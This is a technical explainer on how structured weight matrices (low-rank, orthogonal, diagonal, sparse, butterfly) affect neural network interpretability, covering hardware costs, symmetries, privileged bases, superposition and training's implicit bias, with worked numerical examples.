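# Whether structured weight parameterizations make neural networks easier or harder to interpret

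## Five weight structures and three tests of interpretability

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A weight parameterization is the form in which engineers write and train that matrix. By default, each entry can take any value. Engineers can instead require the matrix to be orthogonal, low-rank, diagonal, sparse, or a product of very sparse "butterfly" factors. They have mostly done so to save memory or computation, or to keep training stable.

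Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, are interested in the same choice for a different reason. Restricting the weights also restricts how the network can store and combine information, and some restrictions may make the network easier to understand. Researchers have tested this idea directly for sparse weights, partly for low-rank ones, mostly indirectly for orthogonal and diagonal ones, and hardly at all for butterfly matrices.

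### The structures and their sizes

A layer computes its output y from its input x as y = Wx, where W is the weight matrix. If x and y each have 1,024 numbers, W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly input j affects output i, and output i is the weighted sum of all 1,024 inputs. In a dense matrix, every entry can be set independently, so W has 1,048,576 weights.

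| Structure | Form of W | Count at 1,024 × 1,024 | Usual reason for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | any matrix | 1,048,576 | the default |
| Low-rank (rank 64) | UV, two thin factors | 131,072 | less memory and computation |
| Diagonal | zero off the diagonal | 1,024 | rescaling coordinates |
| Sparse (1 in 1,000) | nonzero entries anywhere | about 1,050, plus their positions | compression; lately, interpretability |
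| Butterfly | product of ten sparse factors | 20,480 | fast transforms |
| Orthogonal | WWᵀ = I | 523,776 degrees of freedom, normally stored in full | stability; cheap rotations |

A low-rank matrix passes its input through a bottleneck. At rank 64, the factor V turns 1,024 numbers into 64 and the factor U turns those back into 1,024, so the two factors hold 2 × 1,024 × 64 weights, an eighth of the dense count. In *Building on Efficient Foundations*, Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with feedforward layers of this form. With the same amount of training computation, their 464-million-parameter model predicted text about as well as a dense model with 729 million parameters.

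A diagonal matrix does not mix its inputs, since output i is just input i times a number. Most layers need some mixing, so diagonal matrices usually appear as part of a larger structure. The BLAST layers in *Memory-Efficient Acceleration of Block Low-Rank Foundation Models on Resource Constrained GPUs* (2025) cut W into blocks that share low-rank factors, with a separate diagonal matrix for each block. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) puts diagonal and low-rank matrices at two ends of one family, in which each matrix has p low-rank blocks along its diagonal. The matrix is an ordinary low-rank matrix when p = 1 and a diagonal matrix when p equals the width.

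A sparse matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand has almost the same number of nonzero weights as a diagonal matrix, roughly one per row. But training chooses where the weights go, and any input may connect to any output, so storage has to include each weight's position as well as its value. At this size, a position takes up to 20 bits. The number of nonzero entries is the matrix's L0. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse language models to make them readable, and the sparsest had one nonzero weight in a thousand.

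Butterfly matrices come from the fast Fourier transform. Stanford DAWN's *Butterflies Are All You Need* explains that this algorithm splits its input in half, transforms each half, and recombines the results in pairs; repeating the split gives a chain of sparse matrices. A width of 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the chain has ten factors. Each factor has two nonzero entries in every row and column, for a total of 2 × 1,024 × 10 = 20,480. The version in *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2021) reuses one block throughout each factor, which reduces the count to about 4,100. All 1,048,576 entries of the product W can still be nonzero, because exactly one path leads from each input to each output.

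An orthogonal matrix has rows of length one, all at right angles to each other. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, those conditions amount to 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 equations, which leave 523,776 degrees of freedom. Software normally stores the whole matrix, so orthogonality doesn't reduce the number of stored weights. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, and its inverse is its transpose. Engineers adopted it for training stability because signals don't grow or shrink as they pass through it. The benefit looks smaller in current language models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, trained models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters and found that keeping rows at right angles added no reliable benefit beyond controlling each row's length separately.

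The other use is as a rotation. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes rotating activations with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign, before rounding the activations to a few bits. The rotation spreads an unusually large value over many coordinates, and a matching rotation in the next weights cancels the first rotation exactly. A Hadamard matrix is both orthogonal and a butterfly product, so the five structures can overlap.

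### Why scattered zeros run badly

The number of nonzero weights is a poor guide to a network's speed. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, fetch memory in blocks of neighbouring numbers and multiply whole tiles at once. Dao, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pixelated Butterfly* that reading one element takes as long as reading its entire block, and that a network with only 1% of its weights left can be as slow as a dense one if those weights are scattered. If the example matrix is divided into 1,024 blocks of 32 by 32 and one weight in a thousand is nonzero, at random positions, about 64% of the blocks will contain at least one nonzero weight. The chip then has to fetch most of the matrix to use a thousandth of it.

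Irregular zeros also slow down arithmetic, because they typically rule out the chip units that multiply dense tiles. On Nvidia's H100, according to Gao and colleagues, those units deliver about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip delivers about 60 trillion.

Engineers have partial remedies. Recent GPUs support a pattern with at least two zeros in every four neighbouring weights, which at best doubles the speed of multiplication. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a compact storage format with a specialised GPU program. It reports a considerable speedup over other sparse implementations, but for moderately sparse weights, where far more than one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

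Butterfly products have a different problem, because their ten small multiplications must run one after another. *Monarch* (Dao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) merges the ten factors into two block-diagonal ones. At this width, that raises the number of weights from 20,480 to 65,536, yet Monarch layers run up to twice as fast as dense ones. The arrangement of the weights can matter more for speed than their number. Scattered sparsity, which has the best interpretability evidence, is the structure that current hardware runs least efficiently.

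### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Interpretability researchers usually take the feature, rather than the individual weight, as their basic unit. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the familiar example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". This arithmetic works if gender and royalty each have their own direction.

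A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and five features, with the feature directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a readout of its neighbour gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. This false reading, called interference, does little harm if features are rarely active, because two of them are then seldom active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw superposition appear in small trained networks when features were rarely active.

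A layer's coordinate axes form a privileged basis when the architecture or the training makes them different from other directions, most often because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Each of these axes is a neuron. A neuron that responds only to the word "blue" is monosemantic, while one that also responds to legal citations is polysemantic. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but it is not the only possible cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature.

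Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again, many language models predict "Lovelace" by a two-step mechanism called an induction head. First, an attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, adds information to the residual stream at "Lovelace" indicating that the previous word was "Ada". Then a head in a later layer matches the second "Ada" to that information and copies "Lovelace". The two heads and their connections form a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that carries out one behaviour.

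Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation. They replace a unit or weight with zero, or a unit with its average value, and see what changes. If replacing the earlier head's output with its average ruins the prediction of "Lovelace", that head was necessary for the prediction.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for interpreting networks whose neurons are hard to read. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For example, an SAE might turn 1,024 uninformative numbers into two active features, "surname" and "history of computing", out of perhaps 16,000. SAEs are an alternative to constraining the original network's weights, since they leave those weights unchanged. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role. They also warn that dictionary methods can return interpretable features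 even where there is no superposition, so finding such features is only weak evidence of superposition.

### The three tests

Elhage and colleagues measure how much feature i overlaps with the others by projecting every other feature's direction onto its own and summing the squares: Σ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all j ≠ i, where Wⱼ is the direction of feature j and Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length one. A score of zero means the feature is at right angles to every other feature. A score of one or more means some group of other features can trigger its readout as strongly as the feature itself. The five unit-length features on the circle score 1.5 each.

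A separate test is whether each feature aligns with a single coordinate axis, so that a person can read it off one neuron. This test only makes sense in a privileged basis, and even there features often don't align with the axes.

The third test is whether circuits are small and faithful. Gao and colleagues measure size by counting edges, the nonzero weights that connect two units, in the smallest subnetwork they can find that still performs a task. They call this size "only a proxy" for interpretability. A circuit is faithful if it explains what the full network does, not only what a cut-down copy can do. Averaging out everything except the circuit shows whether it is sufficient, and averaging out only the circuit shows whether the network needs it.

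A structure can pass one test and fail another. For example, an orthogonal weight matrix can rotate a plane by 45 degrees. If two features started on the plane's two axes, with one neuron per axis, they now point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They are still at right angles, so their overlap is zero, but both neurons respond to both features. The tests can also give conflicting results within a single family of models. Gao and colleagues found that fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits, whereas more nonzero weights generally made features easier to reduce to on-or-off values.

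Having fewer weights also does not by itself make a network easier to interpret. The butterfly matrix has about a fiftieth as many weights as the dense matrix, yet each output can depend on all 1,024 inputs. The rank-64 layer has an eighth as many weights as the dense layer, but all the information it transmits must pass through a 64-dimensional space, where no more than 64 features can be mutually orthogonal.

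### When the constraint enters

The timing of the constraint also matters. A network trained under the constraint has to learn its features and circuits within it, which can be difficult. Wei and colleagues saw unstable training and slow convergence with low-rank layers. They attribute this partly to the factors not being unique, since for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix C, the pair UC and C⁻¹V computes the same layer as U and V.

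Engineers can also train a dense network first and then replace each matrix with a structured approximation. For sparse matrices they keep the largest entries, and for low-rank ones they truncate the singular value decomposition. In the Monarch paper, Dao and colleagues derive an optimal approximation for Monarch matrices too, but note that the existing methods for butterfly matrices are heuristics without guarantees. In all these cases the dense network has already learned its features, so the experiment shows which features survive the approximation but gives little evidence about what a constrained network would have learned. Rotations are an exception because they don't require approximation. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on the fact that engineers can fuse any orthogonal matrix into a language model's weights without changing what the model computes.

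Finally, the fine-tuning method LoRA freezes the trained matrix W₀ and learns only a low-rank addition to it, giving W₀ + UV. At rank 64, this adds 131,072 trainable weights to 1,048,576 frozen ones. The sum is generally as dense as W₀ and can have full rank. Only the change is low-rank, so a simple LoRA update may explain what fine-tuning did without making the original model easier to interpret.

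## Theory: which weight structures fix a set of coordinates

Suppose one layer computes hidden activations h = W₁x and the next computes the output W₂h. If we replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, the hidden activations become Mh, but the output stays the same for every input because M⁻¹ cancels M. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to explain why it makes no sense to study the individual coordinates of a word embedding. If M can be any invertible matrix, hidden coordinate 7 has no definite meaning, because another network computes the same outputs with something else represented in coordinate 7.

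A constraint on the weights narrows the choice of M, since MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ must both still satisfy it. The changes that preserve both the function and the constraint are the network's symmetries. Symmetries that only renumber the coordinates (a permutation M) or rescale them (a diagonal M) are harmless, because a coordinate that responded only to the word "blue" still does. Any M that does more than this mixes coordinates. A structure that forbids mixing fixes a set of axes; otherwise, individual coordinates need not mean anything.

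A network with two inputs, x₁ for the word "blue" and x₂ for a legal citation, and two hidden coordinates illustrates the difference. Semicolons separate matrix rows, so [1 2; 3 4] has 1 and 2 in the top row.

### Low-rank weights

A low-rank layer W = AB can also be written as (AM)(M⁻¹B) for any invertible M. Wei and colleagues blamed this freedom for unstable training, and it also matters for interpretation. For example, if B = [1 0; 0 1], the hidden coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Choosing M = [1 1; 0 1] gives M⁻¹B = [1 −1; 0 1], which makes the hidden coordinates x₁ − x₂ and x₂. The layer still computes the same function, but its first coordinate changes from monosemantic to polysemantic.

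Even the overlap between features is arbitrary here. The two features originally had the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with an overlap score of zero. After the mixing, their directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the first feature's score is one. The network still computes the same function, because the factor AM exactly undoes the mixing. An overlap score measured inside a bottleneck therefore partly reflects which of many equivalent factorizations training reached.

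Neither the product AB nor the set of input directions that the layer ignores depends on M. This is useful in attention heads, where the score between two words depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. In a head 128 coordinates wide, M has 128² = 16,384 free numbers. Many language models reduce this freedom with rotary position encoding, which marks a word's position by rotating its query and key vectors two coordinates at a time. M must then commute with those rotations. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) shows that this leaves one rotation and one scaling per pair of coordinates, or 128 free numbers. This fixes the pairs of coordinates but not the axes within each pair. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) avoids the problem by studying the query-key product instead of its factors.

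At rank 1 the bottleneck has only one coordinate, so M is a nonzero number. For example, [2 4; 1 2] is the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 2). It is also (4, 2) times (0.5, 1), but in every factorization the layer reads from the direction (1, 2) and writes to the direction (2, 1). Only the scale and sign are arbitrary, so it is reasonable to ask what a rank-1 layer's single direction represents.

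### Orthogonal weights

Let W₁ be the identity, W₂ a 90-degree rotation and M a 45-degree rotation. Then MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ are both 45-degree rotations, so both are orthogonal and together they still rotate by 90 degrees. But the hidden coordinates have changed from x₁ and x₂ to 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and 0.71(x₁ + x₂). Any other rotation M would also keep both matrices orthogonal and their product the same, so requiring orthogonal weights does not fix the hidden coordinates.

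Orthogonality does rule out the M from the low-rank example, because MW₁ stays orthogonal only if M is orthogonal too. Lengths and angles are therefore the same in every equivalent version of the network, so the overlap between two features has a definite value, but the alignment test still has no answer.

### Sparse and diagonal weights

Now let W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [3 0; 0 2], which have four nonzero entries in total. The same 45-degree rotation turns them into two matrices with no zeros. The function is unchanged, but a network limited to four nonzero weights can't use the rotated version. A limit on L0 therefore favours some axes over others, even though nobody specified which.

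Sparsity doesn't always favour a single set of coordinates. Suppose the network has to output x₁ + x₂ and x₂. It can do the addition in the first layer, with W₁ = [1 1; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 0 1], or in the second, with the two matrices swapped. Both versions have five nonzero weights, but the first hidden coordinate is x₁ + x₂ in one and x₁ in the other. If the network must also output x₁, the first version needs two more weights, to subtract x₂ from x₁ + x₂, while the second needs only one, so sparsity then favours the second.

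Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, give a general proof that sparse readouts can fix the coordinates of a shared representation. In their setting, many tasks share the representation, and each task's target can be predicted by a linear readout from a few of the true factors. Without a sparsity constraint, any invertible mixture of the factors fits equally well. If each readout can use no more coordinates than its task has relevant factors, the best representation must match the true factors, apart from order and scale. The proof assumes infinitely many tasks, with readout weights varied enough that mixed coordinates can't keep cancelling by coincidence. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) contains a similar lemma for sparse connections among the hidden factors themselves. Both results assume that the true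 structure is sparse, which may not hold for the text a language model learns from.

Fixing the positions of the zeros in advance removes still more freedom. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman et al., 2024) proves that if every row of each matrix has a different pattern of zeros, even permutations of the hidden neurons break the constraint. Ruling out permutations doesn't change what a single neuron means, but it makes networks easier to compare. Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately, with random constants instead of zeros in the fixed positions, and could often average their weights without first matching up the neurons. Butterfly factors also have fixed zeros, so a general M would break their pattern.

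In a purely diagonal network, M must be diagonal. For example, if W₁ = [3 0; 0 2], any nonzero off-diagonal entry in M produces a nonzero entry in the same position of MW₁. The axes are therefore fixed up to scaling, but they come from the network's input. If the input coordinates are arbitrary, as in a word embedding, the diagonal layer's coordinates are arbitrary too.

### What the nonlinear function adds

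Most networks apply an elementwise function between layers, which restricts M whatever form the weights take. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A change of coordinates before the ReLU is harmless only if an invertible matrix applied afterward can undo it. A 45-degree rotation can't be undone this way. Without the rotation, the ReLU turns the vector (0, −1) into (0, 0). With it, the vector first becomes (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). No invertible matrix can turn (0.71, 0) into (0, 0), because the only vector it sends to (0, 0) is (0, 0) itself.

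*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes each common nonlinear function allows. With no nonlinear function, every invertible matrix is allowed. With ReLU, only permutations combined with positive scalings are allowed, and with the sigmoid function, only permutations. Particular ReLU networks can have extra symmetries. For example, if a neuron outputs zero for every input, its bias can change from 0 to −1 with no effect (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*).

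A dense layer followed by ReLU has a privileged basis even without structured weights. In a network with orthogonal weights and ReLU, the privileged basis also comes from the ReLU. The weight structure matters more where no elementwise function acts, such as inside a low-rank bottleneck or in the residual stream. A transformer contains both cases. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that neighbouring weights can fully absorb a rotation of an attention head's value vectors, but not a rotation of the hidden layer in the feedforward block.

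Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. They rotated a layer's activations by random amounts and counted how many coordinates matched a single concept from a predefined list. In a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU, the count fell as the rotation increased. It didn't fall in a version without that final ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. These two networks also had far fewer matching coordinates in any basis. The results roughly match what the symmetry argument predicts, but the experiment covers only three networks and one way of scoring concepts.

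In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, Bird (2026) deliberately removes the privileged basis by using activation functions that change a vector's length but not its direction. If such a function shrinks vectors of length 5 to length 1, then (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the vector by 90 degrees before or after applying the function gives the same result, (−0.8, 0.6), and this holds for every rotation. On this view, individual neurons are a by-product of applying activation functions one coordinate at a time.

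Bird's networks also show that whether a weight matrix is diagonal can depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Any square matrix can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. In Bird's networks, R and Q can be moved through the nonlinear functions and merged into the neighbouring layers, which ordinary ReLUs would prevent. This leaves the middle layer diagonal and the network's function unchanged. Doing this to every second layer removes about half the weights of a wide, deep network. The resulting one-to-one connections are easy to list in order of strength, and Bird suggests that they could help with interpretation. But the neighbouring layers are still dense, and the new axes are the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks independently, which may or may not be features.

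### Which solution training chooses

Symmetries determine which networks are equivalent. Networks that fit the same training data can still differ on other inputs, and a diagonal structure also favours particular axes by influencing which of these networks training produces. The clearest case is the diagonal linear network, which researchers study because they can solve its training exactly.

The network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, like any linear model, but it stores β as u⊙u − v⊙v, where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each square stands for two diagonal layers with equal weights, and the subtraction allows entries of β to be negative. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) start every entry of u and v at the same small number α, so that β starts at zero, and follow gradient descent with very small steps.

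Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, uᵢ changes at the rate −2gᵢuᵢ and vᵢ at the rate 2gᵢvᵢ. Each rate is proportional to the current value, so the solutions are exponentials: uᵢ = α·exp(sᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α·exp(−sᵢ/2), where sᵢ is −4 times the slope added up over training. Squaring and subtracting gives

βᵢ = α²(exp(sᵢ) − exp(−sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(sᵢ).

Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it perfectly. The slope is always proportional to the inputs, so s₂ is always twice s₁. Training stops where β₁ + 2β₂ = 2.

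| Starting size α | Final β | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) | 1.005 |

Among all perfect fits, the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, is smallest at (0, 1), where it equals 1. The L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, is smallest at (0.4, 0.8). A linear model that trains β directly from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), because every step points along (1, 2). The diagonal network ends near the same place when α is large, but approaches the sparse solution (0, 1) as α shrinks. This happens because β₂ grows faster and fits the data first. Once β₂ is close to 1, exp(s₁) is about 1/α, so β₁ has only reached about α.

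Woodworth and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When many solutions fit the data, training approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm as α goes to zero, and the one with the smallest L2 norm as α goes to infinity. However, α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the smallest-L1 solution. If the inputs are (1.9, 2) instead of (1, 2), the two coordinates grow at almost the same rate. The smallest-L1 solution is still (0, 1), but training from α = 0.01 ends near (0.40, 0.62). To bring β₁ down to about 0.01, α would have to be about 10⁻²⁰. An experiment that fails to find sparse solutions may therefore have started from weights too large to reach them.

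Later work extends the result to the path of training and to deeper networks. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that the average of β over training approximately follows the solutions of the lasso, a regression method with an explicit L1 penalty. Stopping earlier corresponds to a larger penalty and gives a sparser model. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that networks with three or more diagonal layers minimise a weighted L1 norm, whose weights depend on the relative sizes of the starting values. A coordinate's starting values determine how far it has to grow, and the strength of its input's correlation with the target determines how fast it grows. The coordinate that needs the least time grows first, so the starting values can influence which inputs a deep diagonal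 network uses.

"Sparse" here means sparse in the coordinates of the input. Rotating the example's inputs by 45 degrees turns (1, 2) into (−0.71, 2.12), and the least-L1 solution in the new coordinates is (0, 0.94). In the original coordinates, this is (0.67, 0.67), which isn't sparse and makes different predictions on new inputs from the original least-L1 solution, (0, 1). The least-L2 solution is (0.4, 0.8) in the original coordinates, whichever coordinates are used to calculate it.

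The same contrast applies to nonlinear networks. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski et al., 2024) shows that rotating all the inputs doesn't change the predictions of a network with a dense first layer, random starting weights with no preferred direction and gradient descent training. Such a network therefore can't favour solutions that use few input coordinates. If the target is one of d input coordinates, with d large, plus noise of variance 1, any learner with this symmetry still has on average at least about half the error of always answering zero after d training examples, and at least about a tenth after 9d. Replacing each first-layer weight with a product uᵢvᵢ removes the symmetry and allows much smaller errors. This helps when the target is sparse in the input coordinates, but is a handicap when it is sparse in some other basis.

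The result doesn't carry over neatly to low-rank factors. The natural matrix counterpart of the L1 norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the entries of Λ in the decomposition RΛQᵀ. As Berthier notes, the nuclear norm doesn't correctly describe what training does to a product of two dense matrices. Even if it did, training would favour low rank rather than particular axes, because rotating a matrix doesn't change its nuclear norm.

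### Why fixed axes may still be unreadable

The diagonal network also illustrates an objection to the whole symmetry argument. The network has the same symmetries at α = 1 and at α = 0.01, but it reaches a sparse solution only at α = 0.01. The meaning of the coordinates therefore depends on training, within the limits set by symmetry.

Training can favour certain coordinates that the architecture leaves free. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours certain scales. Multiplying one factor of a low-rank layer by 10 and dividing the other by 10 changes the penalty, so training settles on a particular balance between them. Rotating the bottleneck leaves the penalty unchanged, so rotations remain free. The optimizer can also favour certain coordinates. Jackson (2023), in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*, points out that plain gradient descent respects the rotation symmetry of a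 transformer but the widely used Adam optimizer does not. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out such effects.

A fixed axis also need not correspond to a human concept. No rotation can change the response of a hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), but if x₁ represents "blue" and x₂ represents legal citations, the neuron responds to both. A diagonal network trained on images favours solutions that use few pixels, but a single pixel is rarely a meaningful feature.

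If ReLU axes lined up with natural features, networks trained from different random starting points should learn roughly the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues checked this by connecting the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another. When the connection could be any linear map plus a constant offset, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell noticeably more, though still by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. The two networks had learned similar information but divided it differently among their neurons.

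## Theory: how weight structure affects superposition

Fixing a layer's axes doesn't determine how many features share each axis. Elhage and colleagues study superposition in a toy model built around a low-rank matrix and small enough to work through by hand.

### A low-rank stand-in for the identity

The input x lists the strengths of n features, most of which are usually zero. A matrix W with m rows compresses x into m numbers, and the transpose of W expands them again:

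output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and the bias b so that the output reproduces x. If m were as large as n, WᵀW could be the identity matrix. When m is smaller than n, WᵀW has rank at most m, so training has to find a low-rank matrix that still lets the output reproduce x well enough. Column i of W, called wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ. Because the same matrix encodes and decodes, the overlaps have definite values, unlike those inside a general low-rank layer.

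Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

W = [0.5 0.5 −1; 0.87 −0.87 0]

WᵀW = [1 −0.5 −0.5; −0.5 1 −0.5; −0.5 −0.5 1]

With no bias, the network gives these outputs:

| Active features | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

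The ReLU fully corrects the first case. In the second, both features come out at half strength. In the third, the compressed vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could recover the features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature independently equals 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. If the model instead gives two features a dimension each and always outputs the average value of the third, the error is about 0.048. In this example, the triangle is better whenever features are active less than a third of the time. Without the ReLU, the triangle's error at 5% would be 0.071 even with the best bias, so it would be better to drop a feature. Elhage and colleagues explain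 that a purely linear version of the model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They call this the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

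The total capacity can never exceed the rank of W, which is the most direct effect of a low-rank constraint on superposition. If 1,024 features pass through a rank-64 bottleneck, their average capacity is at most 1/16, however training arranges them. If their directions all have length one, their average overlap score is at least 15, by a standard bound that Shi and colleagues review. But the rank doesn't limit the number of features. Training could also keep only 64 of them, at right angles to one another, and drop the other 960. Capacity describes only the geometry, so a feature with a capacity of 1/16 may be easy or hard to recover, depending on the decoder and on which features are active together.

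### Orthogonal and diagonal weights

The two rows of the triangle's W are orthogonal, since 0.5 × 0.87 − 0.5 × 0.87 − 1 × 0 = 0. They also have the same length, so WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity. Dividing W by √1.5 satisfies the constraint WWᵀ = I exactly, but the three features still overlap. So an orthogonality constraint on the rows doesn't prevent superposition. It also guarantees that the capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, because every direction in the compressed space is used.

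Requiring the columns of the weight matrix to be orthogonal would prevent superposition, but at most two nonzero columns can be orthogonal in a plane. A network with three features and two dimensions would therefore have to drop one feature.

A square orthogonal layer has no such choice to make. Because it preserves angles, any superposition in its input passes through unchanged.

Diagonal layers can change the angles between features, but they can't add dimensions. Multiplying the triangle's second coordinate by 0.58 puts the first two features at right angles, but it also widens the angle between the third and each of them from 120 to 135 degrees, which moves the overlap to those pairs. The first two features' capacities fall from 2/3 to 1/2 while the third's stays at 2/3, so the total falls from 2 to 1.67.

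Structure can at least keep every overlap small. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), most feature directions come from a fixed formula applied to their index numbers rather than from training. No two of these unit-length directions in d dimensions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, which is 0.063 in 1,024 dimensions. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, no arrangement can keep the largest overlap much below 1/√d, or 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions, so the formula's largest overlap is at most about twice the smallest possible.

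### How training divides the dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues analysed a model they could solve exactly to find out which features share neurons. The target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has D neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network's output is the sum of the results. If one neuron handles two features, it computes something like (x₁ + x₂)², which contains the unwanted term 2x₁x₂. That term is zero unless both features are active, so sharing adds little error when features are sparse.

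The precise condition involves the kurtosis k of the features, which is the average of x⁴ after scaling x to have variance 1. It is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. If k is above 3, the best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. The number λ is the same for every feature and makes the capacities add up to D.

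For example, with three features of importances 2, 1 and 0.5, two neurons, and k = 11 (features active about 16% of the time and uniformly distributed when active), the capacities are 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The most important feature gets its own dimension and the other two share one. If the third feature's importance falls to 0.2 or below, it gets no capacity and the second feature gets a full dimension. A tighter rank limit lowers D, so some features that had their own dimension must share one or go unrepresented. The formula assumes that features are independent, and it gives the best solution, which training may not reach.

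Scherlis and colleagues also prove that whenever the capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, W splits into blocks along its diagonal, after a suitable rotation of the hidden space and a reordering of the features. Within a block, the rows have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, as in the triangle. Features in different blocks don't interfere with each other.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The matrix WWᵀ is then diagonal, with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. For unit-length directions, the capacities are the reciprocals of these entries, so rock, paper and scissors each have capacity 2/3, and heads and tails each have 1/2. Reordering the features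 doesn't change WWᵀ, so we can find the blocks from it without knowing which features belong together.

Block size depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues' model, which must reproduce every feature separately, often forms many small blocks, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The sum-of-squares model forms one large block containing all the features that share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to the lengths of the feature directions. In a single large block, each feature's capacity determines the length of its direction, up to an overall scale, which happens to suit the sum-of-squares loss. Small blocks can scale independently, which seems to suit the reconstruction loss better, but the capacities within each block must add up to a whole number.

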